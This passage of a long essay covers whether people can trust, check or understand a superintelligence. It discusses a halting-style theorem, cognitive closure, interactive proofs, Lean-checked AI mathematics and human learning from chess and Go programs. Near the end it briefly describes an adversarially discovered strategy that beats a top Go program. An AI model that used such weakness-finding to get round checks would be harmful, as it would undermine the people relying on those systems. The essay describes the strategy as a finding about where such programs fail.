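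Trust matters more in the full version, where *M* may use randomness or run forever. Instead of running *M*, *Q* takes as input a program and a supposed record of *M* examining that program. It checks the record line by line, which always takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", *Q* runs the program on the same input and returns a different output from the program's. Otherwise *Q* stops at once. If *M* is accurate, any program it classifies as well-behaved will stop, so *Q* always stops too. But if a genuine record showed *M* classifying *Q* as well-behaved, *Q*'s output on that record would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. *Q* now has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can confirm that it is well-behaved by trying them all.

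Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma without requiring *M* to be accurate, but the lemma needs this condition. A system that classifies every program as well-behaved will classify *Q* that way too, and *Q* will then call itself forever and never produce an output. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

Retraining *M* to give the right answer about *Q* would produce a new system with its own version of *Q*. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks, including checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state.

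### What the result depends on

The theorem resembles the argument of Lucas and Penrose that people surpass every machine, but Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish the two. Lucas needed the mathematician to know that the machine was consistent, and he could not show that she did. In the theorem, the definition of trust supplies the corresponding assumption. People can prove only that *if* *M* is accurate, *Q* is well-behaved, and *M* can prove this as well. People who conclude that *Q* is well-behaved because they trust *M* may be wrong if *M* makes mistakes.

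*M* cannot drop the "if" in the same way. If it assumed it was accurate and answered "well-behaved", its answer would make *Q* misbehave. People can give that answer safely because *Q* does not depend on what they say. A second computer could too, even one running a simple program that answers "well-behaved" to everything.

The same thing can happen between two people. Suppose Ann never gives a wrong answer, though she sometimes declines to answer, and someone asks her, "Will you respond to this question with anything other than yes?" She would be wrong to say yes, and also wrong to say no, because "no" is something other than yes. So she has to stay silent, and Bob, who trusts her, can see that the correct answer was yes. By a definition that requires her to solve every problem he can, Ann falls short of Bob's level, but it would be odd to conclude that she is less intelligent than he is.

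The theorem counts an AI as accurate only if it never makes a mistake, so it would not apply to one that made one mistake in a billion answers, even though such an AI would be extremely useful. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, calibration. If a calibrated system answers "halts" with a certain probability, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of it. They prove that for any calibrated system that always finishes, some program halts with a probability of at least 99 percent, yet the system never gives an answer about it.

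This requirement is still strict, because the system has to meet it for every program it gives an answer about. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain, even if some of her forecasts are badly wrong. The theorem does not rule out a human-level system that is calibrated in that sense.

Another version of the theorem applies to machines with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, people who trust *M* can prove in a few lines that a certain program will not stop within *T* steps. If *M* runs for slightly fewer than *T* steps, it has to answer "don't know" about that program. With slightly more time, it could run the program and confirm that it doesn't stop within *T* steps. This version therefore limits only what *M* can answer before a deadline, and a faster machine might have no trouble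 with the same program.

Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from proofs, tests or both, but a proof that *M* is accurate could not come from *M*'s own axioms, *F*. Suppose *M* searches for proofs in *F* and answers "well-behaved" whenever it finds a proof that a program is well-behaved. If *F* proved that *M* was accurate, it would also prove that *Q* is well-behaved. *M* would eventually find that proof and answer "well-behaved", which would make the answer wrong. Knowledge that *M* is accurate must therefore come from something beyond *F*, such as stronger axioms or long experience with *M*. However, experience with *M* on ordinary programs would be weaker evidence about its accuracy on a program designed to make it fail.

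## Whether human thought has a fixed ceiling

A superintelligence might reach some conclusions for reasons that no person could ever grasp, however patiently it explained them. People would have to take its word for these conclusions, as they already do when they can't follow someone's reasons, usually because they lack the time or training. But here more time would not help. Human thought would have a fixed ceiling, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure. The opposing thesis, the universality of thought, is that a human could understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time and memory. Both theses are about comprehension rather than prediction.

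### What other animals cannot think

Vinge argued for a ceiling mainly by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He had softened his claim ten years earlier, but he still thought he held the event horizon view more firmly than most people. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he suggested that the closest parallel to the singularity may be the rise of humankind among the animals.

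Wolpert, who proved that no two devices can strongly infer each other, gives a more detailed example in *A sliver of reality* (2022). His dog can fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that people make its food cans out of rocks, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of the same stuff. The dog isn't curious about any of this because it doesn't know there is anything to be curious about, and if people had similar limits, they would not notice them either.

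In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet, from mysteries, which they are not. He used rats to illustrate such limits. A rat can learn a complicated maze, but no rat will ever learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. He thought that whatever prepares a mind to do some things well also leaves it unprepared for others. For example, a child can learn to speak from a fairly small sample of speech because its brain is prepared for languages of a certain kind.

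The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that almost any theory of the mind implies some limit on what a mind can understand, which he called epistemic boundedness. These theories differ on what a mind starts with, but all of them include some built-in structure, which determines the ideas a mind can form. Some truths might require ideas outside that range.

This leaves open whether there is any such truth. A mind with a fixed starting point may have no ceiling, just as the 26 letters of the alphabet are enough to write every possible English book. But a mind that never runs out of new ideas may still have a ceiling, just as someone who starts at zero and can only add twos will reach infinitely many numbers but never an odd one.

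### McGinn's argument for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for a specific human limit. His *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real. Monkeys may grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a species that can grasp everything.

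Permanent ignorance does not always result from cognitive closure, meaning a limit of the human mind itself. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, note that an extraterrestrial would be in the same predicament, whatever its mental powers.

McGinn uses an imaginary mind to show how someone could recognise a problem and be unable to solve it. Every idea this mind has is a copy of something it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought was true of people. It could watch water freeze and wonder why, but the explanation involves molecules, which it has never perceived, so it could never form the idea it needed. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that people were in this position about matter and would never learn what makes things solid, though McGinn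 accepts that Locke now looks wrong.

In a 1930 lecture in Königsberg, the day after Gödel announced his first theorem there, the mathematician David Hilbert described another failed guess of this kind. In the passage, which *Visibility Theory* (2026) reprints, Hilbert recalls that the philosopher Auguste Comte wanted an example of a problem that science would certainly never solve, and chose the chemical composition of the stars. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen then solved it by analysing light. Hilbert concluded that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none. One bad example doesn't prove that, and the obstacle in Comte's example was a lack of evidence, since he didn't doubt that people could understand the answer.

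McGinn's own candidate is the question of how the brain produces consciousness. He admits that the comparison with animals shows only that people *could* be closed to the answer, like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, and that centuries of failure are suggestive rather than conclusive. One of his arguments that people really are closed to it concerns bats, which find their way by echoes:

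1. You cannot grasp what an experience is like unless you have had experiences of that kind. Someone born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and people cannot grasp what echolocation is like for a bat.
2. A full theory of how brains produce consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences.
3. Anyone who understood that explanation would grasp what those experiences are like.
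4. So people could not understand the full theory.

The third step is doubtful, because a theory might explain which brain processes produce an experience without conveying what the experience is like. The argument also wouldn't rule out people explaining their own experiences. And it has little to do with intelligence, since a bat already knows what echolocation is like, and a superintelligence that had never had a bat's experiences would not know this any more than people do.

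Critics have found the rest of McGinn's case equally inconclusive. The philosopher Diana Pérez says this of his arguments that rely on the mind being made up of specialised modules. According to Arias Domínguez's *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (2019), McGinn himself acknowledges that cognitive closure is an intuition and not properly an argument.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, so the lack of an answer doesn't baffle it. People understand the question about consciousness well enough to be baffled, and Dennett wanted an example of an animal that understands a question but could never understand the answer. This is a good objection to McGinn, who names a question that people already ask. It is weaker against Vinge, whose goldfish was not baffled by the interview either. If a superintelligence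 were beyond people in that way, they might be unable to ask the questions it was answering.

### A threshold that people may have crossed

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, Hanson argued that people differ from goldfish in kind, not only in degree. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which cannot. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. Hanson accepted that the best account of some future minds might need new concepts, but he saw little reason to think those concepts could not be explained to people. He added that humanity is not bound by the limits of individuals. For example, no single person knows how to make every part of an airliner, but groups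 of people build them.

Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, imagined a superintelligence that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because they are wired into it, as a simple sense of number may be wired into dogs. It would start far ahead of people and explore faster, but Sullivan thought a broad-minded person with enough time and interest could learn the truths it found. He compared the difference to that between computers with 4 kilobytes and 16 megabytes of memory. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could support the belief that anything stands so far above people. Vinge replied that he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers or to discover why anything exists.

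The physicist David Deutsch defends the most ambitious version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". A universal computer can run any program, and Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate any physical system, including any brain. A superintelligence's thinking would then be a computation that people could also carry out, given enough time and memory. If their brains are too slow or too small, they can use machines to help.

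Deutsch also argues that people cannot understand just a small region of reality surrounded by things that nobody could ever explain. Whatever was outside would affect what happened inside, so people's explanations of the inside would be no good either. This goes too far, because an explanation can be correct within its scope even if the people who found it could never have found the deeper one. Nineteenth-century chemists, for example, correctly worked out the proportions in which many substances combine without knowing about the electrons that bind them.

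### Carrying out steps and understanding them

A person could carry out a superintelligence's steps with pencil and paper, just as she could work out Deep Blue's moves by hand. If a conclusion took 10^15 steps, she would need about 32 million years at one step a second.

Even if she lived that long, she might not understand the result. Each step might be as simple as changing a 0 to a 1, so she could complete them all and get the same answer as the superintelligence without knowing what question it answered.

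The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many of his critics replied that the whole system of the man, the book and his notes understands Chinese, though they agreed that the man does not. If the critics are right, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might produce a great deal of understanding without having any of it herself.

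A system can be capable of any computation without understanding anything. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells, can carry out any computation, but presumably nobody thinks that the cells understand what they compute. Deutsch agrees that a universal computer does not automatically explain things. A laptop is universal, but it explains nothing without the right program. His thesis therefore also requires a second kind of universality, the human mind's ability to find or learn every explanation there is. Neither Turing's work nor any other theorem establishes this.

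Searle's man could still learn Chinese by taking lessons. Similarly, a person who wanted to understand a superintelligence's conclusion would not have to copy every step. She could ask for the main idea, try it on small examples, and look for patterns. Defenders of universality have to show that these methods will always work eventually, while defenders of a ceiling have to show that they will sometimes fail.

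### Whether more memory can make a difference in kind

Sullivan's two computers differ only in size. The smaller one can run the larger one's programs, though more slowly, if it has a disk to hold whatever doesn't fit in its memory. People can use paper in the same way. But understanding how the parts of something fit together may require having them in mind at the same time. If someone plays a tune at one note a day, for example, a listener who hears every note still won't hear them as a tune.

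People can keep very few interacting factors in mind at once. In 2005, the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience in interpreting data to read graphs of such factors. People might prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, for instance, but more strongly if the cake is chocolate, and that difference might itself depend on whether the cake has icing. Participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting factors than with three. With five, they did no better than chance.

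Learning can get around this limit. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game and a beginner only about four, but the master did hardly any better than the beginner when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned to see common groups, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it, as single items. Similarly, a beginning mathematics student struggles with every part of the definition of a rate of change, but a year later treats it as one idea and uses it to build others.

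This works only if the parts fall into groups that make sense on their own. In Newton's theory, for example, gravity acts between pairs of bodies, so someone who understands how two bodies attract each other also understands the law for a thousand, even if she cannot calculate where they will go. But suppose an idea had a thousand parts, and what each part did depended on all the others at once, with no simpler pattern. People could write the idea down and calculate with it, but they would have no smaller groups to learn first. A mind that could hold all thousand parts together might see how they fit, in which case extra memory would have produced a difference in kind.

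Nobody knows whether any important truth is like this. Progress in physics has been encouraging so far, but a superintelligence's plans might be harder to analyze than the laws of nature.

In *The end of inquiry?*, Boudry and co-authors ask whether the end of science would feel like hitting a brick wall or slowly getting stuck in a swamp. Closure in McGinn's sense would be a wall, because no amount of effort could get through it. Limits of speed and memory are more like a swamp, because each new idea would take longer to learn than the one before, until a lifetime was too short to reach the next. Someone held back by these limits might find it hard to tell them from closure.

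### Notation, instruments and other people

The experiments with graphs and chess positions tested people's unaided memory. *The end of science*, which Boudry and Vlerick wrote with Taner Edis in 2020, distinguishes bare brains from scaffolded brains, which have the support of tools, notations and other people. Few people can multiply 7,846 by 3,972 in their heads, but most can do it on paper with ordinary numerals. Telescopes, graphs, computers and colleagues also extend the mind. Biological limits on the brain therefore need not limit what people can find out, as the title of Vlerick's *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014) puts it.

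Vlerick and Boudry's main objection to McGinn is that he runs together two meanings of "understand". People understand part of the world in the representational sense if they have a true and coherent theory of it. They understand a theory in the psychological sense if it makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn describes how bewildering consciousness is, which concerns the psychological sense, and concludes that people can never find the true theory. There are four possible situations:

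| Can people find the true theory? | Does a theory make sense to them? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | Eclipses |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |
| No | Yes, but a false one | Popular theories of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

McGinn overlooks theories that people can use and test even though they find it hard to picture what those theories describe. Quantum theory is an example. Suppose that a particle can reach a detector by two routes. The theory gives each route a number, called an amplitude, then adds the two numbers and squares the result to get the probability that the particle arrives. If the amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, the particle arrives a quarter of the time when either route is open alone, but never when both are open. A schoolchild can do this sum, and experiments have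 confirmed the theory extremely well. People can picture two waves cancelling out, but they find it hard to picture how this happens to a single particle that detectors only ever find in one place.

Quantum theory may not be the best example of a true theory that people cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry describe superposition as a particle being in two locations at once, which is a disputed interpretation. Physicists agree about the calculations but have argued for about a century over what the calculations describe. People may be confused because nobody has yet found or agreed on the right explanation, rather than because they have it and cannot understand it.

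Even if the example is good, it supports science more than it supports the claim that human thought is universal. A scientist who wants true theories can be content with the second row. But someone who hopes to understand a superintelligence would get a correct account of its thinking that made no sense to anyone, which is close to what Vinge feared. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* illustrates this with the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which announces that the answer to the ultimate question is 42. Quantum theory is much more useful than that answer, because physicists can use it to predict the results of new experiments.

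People can also learn to make sense of strange theories. Vlerick and Boudry quote Robert McCauley, who observed that a moving Earth, deadly organisms too small to see, and solid objects that are mostly empty space once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. In a later preprint, Boudry and Vlerick argue that scientists can extend their intuitive understanding by combining mental tools in endless ways, and conclude that there is no good reason to suspect a limit to what humans can comprehend.

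Wolpert is less confident in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), which describes language as perhaps the most important tool people have added to their minds, but a "horribly limited" one. A tool may only let people do more of what they could already do, as writing lets them store more words than memory can hold. Wolpert also asks whether mathematics has the same limits as the language people write it in, since every proof and theory is a finite string of symbols.

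There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers can never have a name or description of their own. A superintelligent computer would have the same limit, because it also stores everything as finite strings. Wolpert also considers a hierarchy of imaginary machines. The first has an "oracle", a device that always solves the halting problem for ordinary computers. It cannot solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so a second machine needs a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A mind with such an oracle could do things that no person with paper could, but a computer program, however intelligent, would be at the bottom of the hierarchy, as we are.

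Some tools might eventually change the brain itself. Vinge told Orban about a conversation in 1982 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with him about almost everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said "I intend to ride that curve", and expected to understand what was going on as it happened. Vinge conceded in 2008 that if people become smarter along the way, his claim that the future would be unintelligible might not matter. But that wouldn't settle whether human thought has a ceiling now, because what enhanced people could understand doesn't show what unenhanced people could.

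### What neither side can prove

In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis try to put the burden of proof on those who believe in closure. They argue that since people can combine their tools in endless ways, anyone who calls something a mystery should show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it. Their opponents can hardly meet this demand, because nobody could check every combination. But the paper's own position needs proof too. An endless supply of combinations may still miss something, just as adding twos never produces an odd number, and the paper's abstract gives no proof that it misses nothing. Vlerick and Boudry were more cautious in 2017, when they wrote that they had refuted McGinn's argument but had not shown that the human mind is open to everything.

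Those who believe in a ceiling cannot prove that a superintelligence would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond a goldfish's. The comparison shows that some minds lack concepts that others have, but not that there is another threshold above general language and abstract thought. Nobody has ever observed a mind beyond such a threshold.

Those who believe in universality cannot prove that everything a mind can understand breaks down into steps that a person could grasp and put back together. They can point to a long record of success with ideas that once seemed impossible, but humans came up with most of those ideas, so the record includes few that humans could not have had. Researchers have begun to test whether people can learn concepts that machines discovered first. Sullivan, who believed that all intelligent beings can comprehend the same things, added as a corollary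 that he might never know if he was wrong.

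## Checking and learning from results that people could not produce

Machines now produce results that people had tried and failed to find, so researchers can begin to test how well people follow a mind ahead of their own. People might be able to check such a result, and perhaps also learn the idea behind it. Checking is usually much easier than learning the idea, and sometimes requires no understanding of why the result is true.

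### Questioning a stronger mind

A weak questioner can sometimes verify a claim from a far stronger mind, even if she does not trust it. The standard example uses graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can move the dots of one around, with the lines still attached, until it looks exactly like the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot, but no rearrangement turns one graph into the other.

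If two large graphs are isomorphic, someone who knows how they match can prove it by listing which dot corresponds to which. It is harder to prove that they are not, because every possible matching has to fail. With only 60 dots, there are more matchings than atoms in the observable universe. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a way for a powerful prover to convince a questioner that two graphs differ:

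1. The questioner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She redraws it with the dots in a random order and shows the prover only this copy.
3. The prover says which graph the copy came from.
4. They repeat this as often as she likes, with a new toss each time.

If the graphs really differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, scrambled copies of one look just like scrambled copies of the other, so even the most intelligent prover can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. (This is the chance that a prover making a false claim would pass the test. How likely the claim is to be false also depends on how plausible it was to begin with.)

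After 20 correct answers, the questioner has good reason to believe that the graphs differ, but she has learned nothing about why. She tossed the coin herself, so she knew each correct answer before the prover gave it. She could have written out the whole conversation on her own, so a transcript would not convince anybody else.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this kind of questioning works for a wide range of problems. His theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, is that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a questioner with limited time of the answers to exactly those yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Limited" and "moderate" here mean growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether White can force a win on a very large chessboard if games may last only a moderate number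 of moves. The questioner could never check every line of play, but a superintelligence that had worked out the answer could convince her of it.

The method turns the question into a claim about a sum with an enormous number of terms, then tests the claim at random points. A small example shows how this catches a lie. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*, and suppose the prover must report the total of *f* over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but the prover claims it is 5.

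The questioner asks for the subtotal over *y* as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 4*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 4. Sending it would expose the lie, so the prover sends a different formula, such as 5*x*, whose values add to 5. The questioner then picks a random number between 1 and a million, say 7, and asks the prover to show that the subtotal at *x* = 7 is 35. The true subtotal is 28, so the prover has to lie again. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that her random number lets the prover go back to telling the truth. She deals with *y* in the same way, which leaves a single value of *f* that she can calculate herself.

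With a hundred variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the questioner needs only a hundred rounds. The full proof uses curves as well as straight lines and builds on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

This method doesn't require an honest prover or a clever questioner, but it does require an exact question. Nobody knows how to turn "would this plan be good for people?" into a sum, so a superintelligence could not use the method to convince anyone of the answer.

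### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians accepted proofs they could not read in full long before AI produced any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent over a thousand hours checking that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours.

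This plan is easy to understand, but it has too many cases to check by hand. Many mathematicians felt that the proof established the theorem without explaining it. Neil Robertson and colleagues later reduced the list to 633 arrangements, which is still far too many to check by hand.

A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek is a more extreme case. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but the proof shows that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7,825 ways to colour that many numbers. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce these to just under a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through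 in about two days. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and a person would need about 250,000 years to read that much ordinary text without a break.

A separate program checked the proof, so there is little reason to doubt it. But the proof's only explanation for why 7,825 is the limit is that every attempt to colour that many numbers fails. Nobody has found a better explanation, and there may not be one. If there isn't, a superintelligence would not understand the result any better than people do, although it could check the proof faster.

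### What a formal checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Quanta Magazine*'s *Transformation* describes how quickly AI has learned to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. Two months later, its researchers said they could do the same in 30 hours.

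Formal checking also helps with mathematics that people produced but could not fully grasp. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had fully understood it. In November, the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version of the proof and said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable.

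If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless there is a bug in the core program. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's counting numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them, which makes 2 − 3 + 3 equal 3 instead of 2. A careless translator could turn a true theorem into a false one this way, or a hard problem into an easy one. Checking the statement requires people who understand the question, but it is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter.

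A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a wrong proof of this claim, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and used them to write a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

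Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down after a smooth start. The model's answer was yes, and OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. In one step, the bound in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the bound in the Lean code requires five, so the code proves less. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

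Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper's own argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the theorem is true, but people who study the paper are not studying the proof the computer checked.

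The paper by Bastounis and colleagues also argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose is ambiguous. This claim, like the halting problem, concerns a single method that has to work for every input. Mathematicians can still resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper, by asking its authors if necessary.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

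A proof checker can tell people that a result is correct, but it can't give them the idea behind it. Researchers have tested whether people can learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that beat Stockfish after learning by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not have.

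AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that could account for the plans it chose, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it involved features of AlphaZero's games that were missing from human games, and if a second AI that lacked the concept improved after training on examples of it. They then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles.

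Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct only if it was the one that AlphaZero chose. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

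| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | On new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each of them improved, but the numbers are small, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. However, the scoring may have missed some learning, because in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

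Their comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which tempted the opponent to drive it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the same square. This took two moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakened the squares around the enemy king, which in one line made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained in detail what provoking the pawn had achieved.

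Attempts to teach other concepts failed. One concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had not learned the concept. They suggested that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that four examples were too few.

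AlphaZero is much stronger than any of these players, but its ideas were close to theirs. It used familiar notions such as space, material and king safety, but weighted them unusually. The study therefore shows that a large difference in performance can come from ideas that experts can learn. It can't show that experts could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas, because it left out any that the method could not find or that the second AI could not learn. A superintelligence working on something less confined than chess might also use notions that nobody has a name for.

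### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from the board game Go covers many more people over a much longer period. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, who at first suspected a mistake. Within a few years, professionals were studying with similar programs, which estimate how good each possible move is.

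Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined the effect in a 2023 study, also in *PNAS*. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the difference between the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. The program had to evaluate 58 billion game patterns.

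Move quality had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also left familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves had been. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break away from traditional strategies and explore.

A player can copy a good move without understanding it, so better moves alone don't prove that players understood more. Memory helps most in the opening, where positions recur. To do well later in the game, a player must recognise when an idea applies to a position nobody has seen before. The scale of the improvement shows that human play had not reached its limit in 2016, even after centuries of study, but it doesn't show how close the best players have come to the programs' understanding.

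People have also learned from one machine how to beat another. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training a second program to find weaknesses in the first. The player slowly surrounds a group of the opponent's stones while distracting the opponent with moves elsewhere, a danger that human players easily see. A system can therefore be much better than people overall and still fail to detect something that they understand.

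### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

Unlike chess and Go, which have fixed rules, mathematics also involves inventing new concepts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use.

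Many of the results are easy to state. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from the collection, lists a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Other results need more background, but experts grasped them immediately. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Earlier mathematicians had shown that a region near the edge of the relevant area contains no zeros, but that region got thinner further up. The model's claimed result is a zero-free strip of constant width. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who explained this difference in a few sentences and said that the result would have won a human a Fields Medal,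 the highest award in mathematics.

Sources agree that most of the results came without Lean proofs, but disagree about how many had them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share at 42 percent in *On mass-produced math*, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent. Leech and colleagues added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

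The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a calculation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics, but nobody yet knows how many errors remain in the proofs that no computer has checked.

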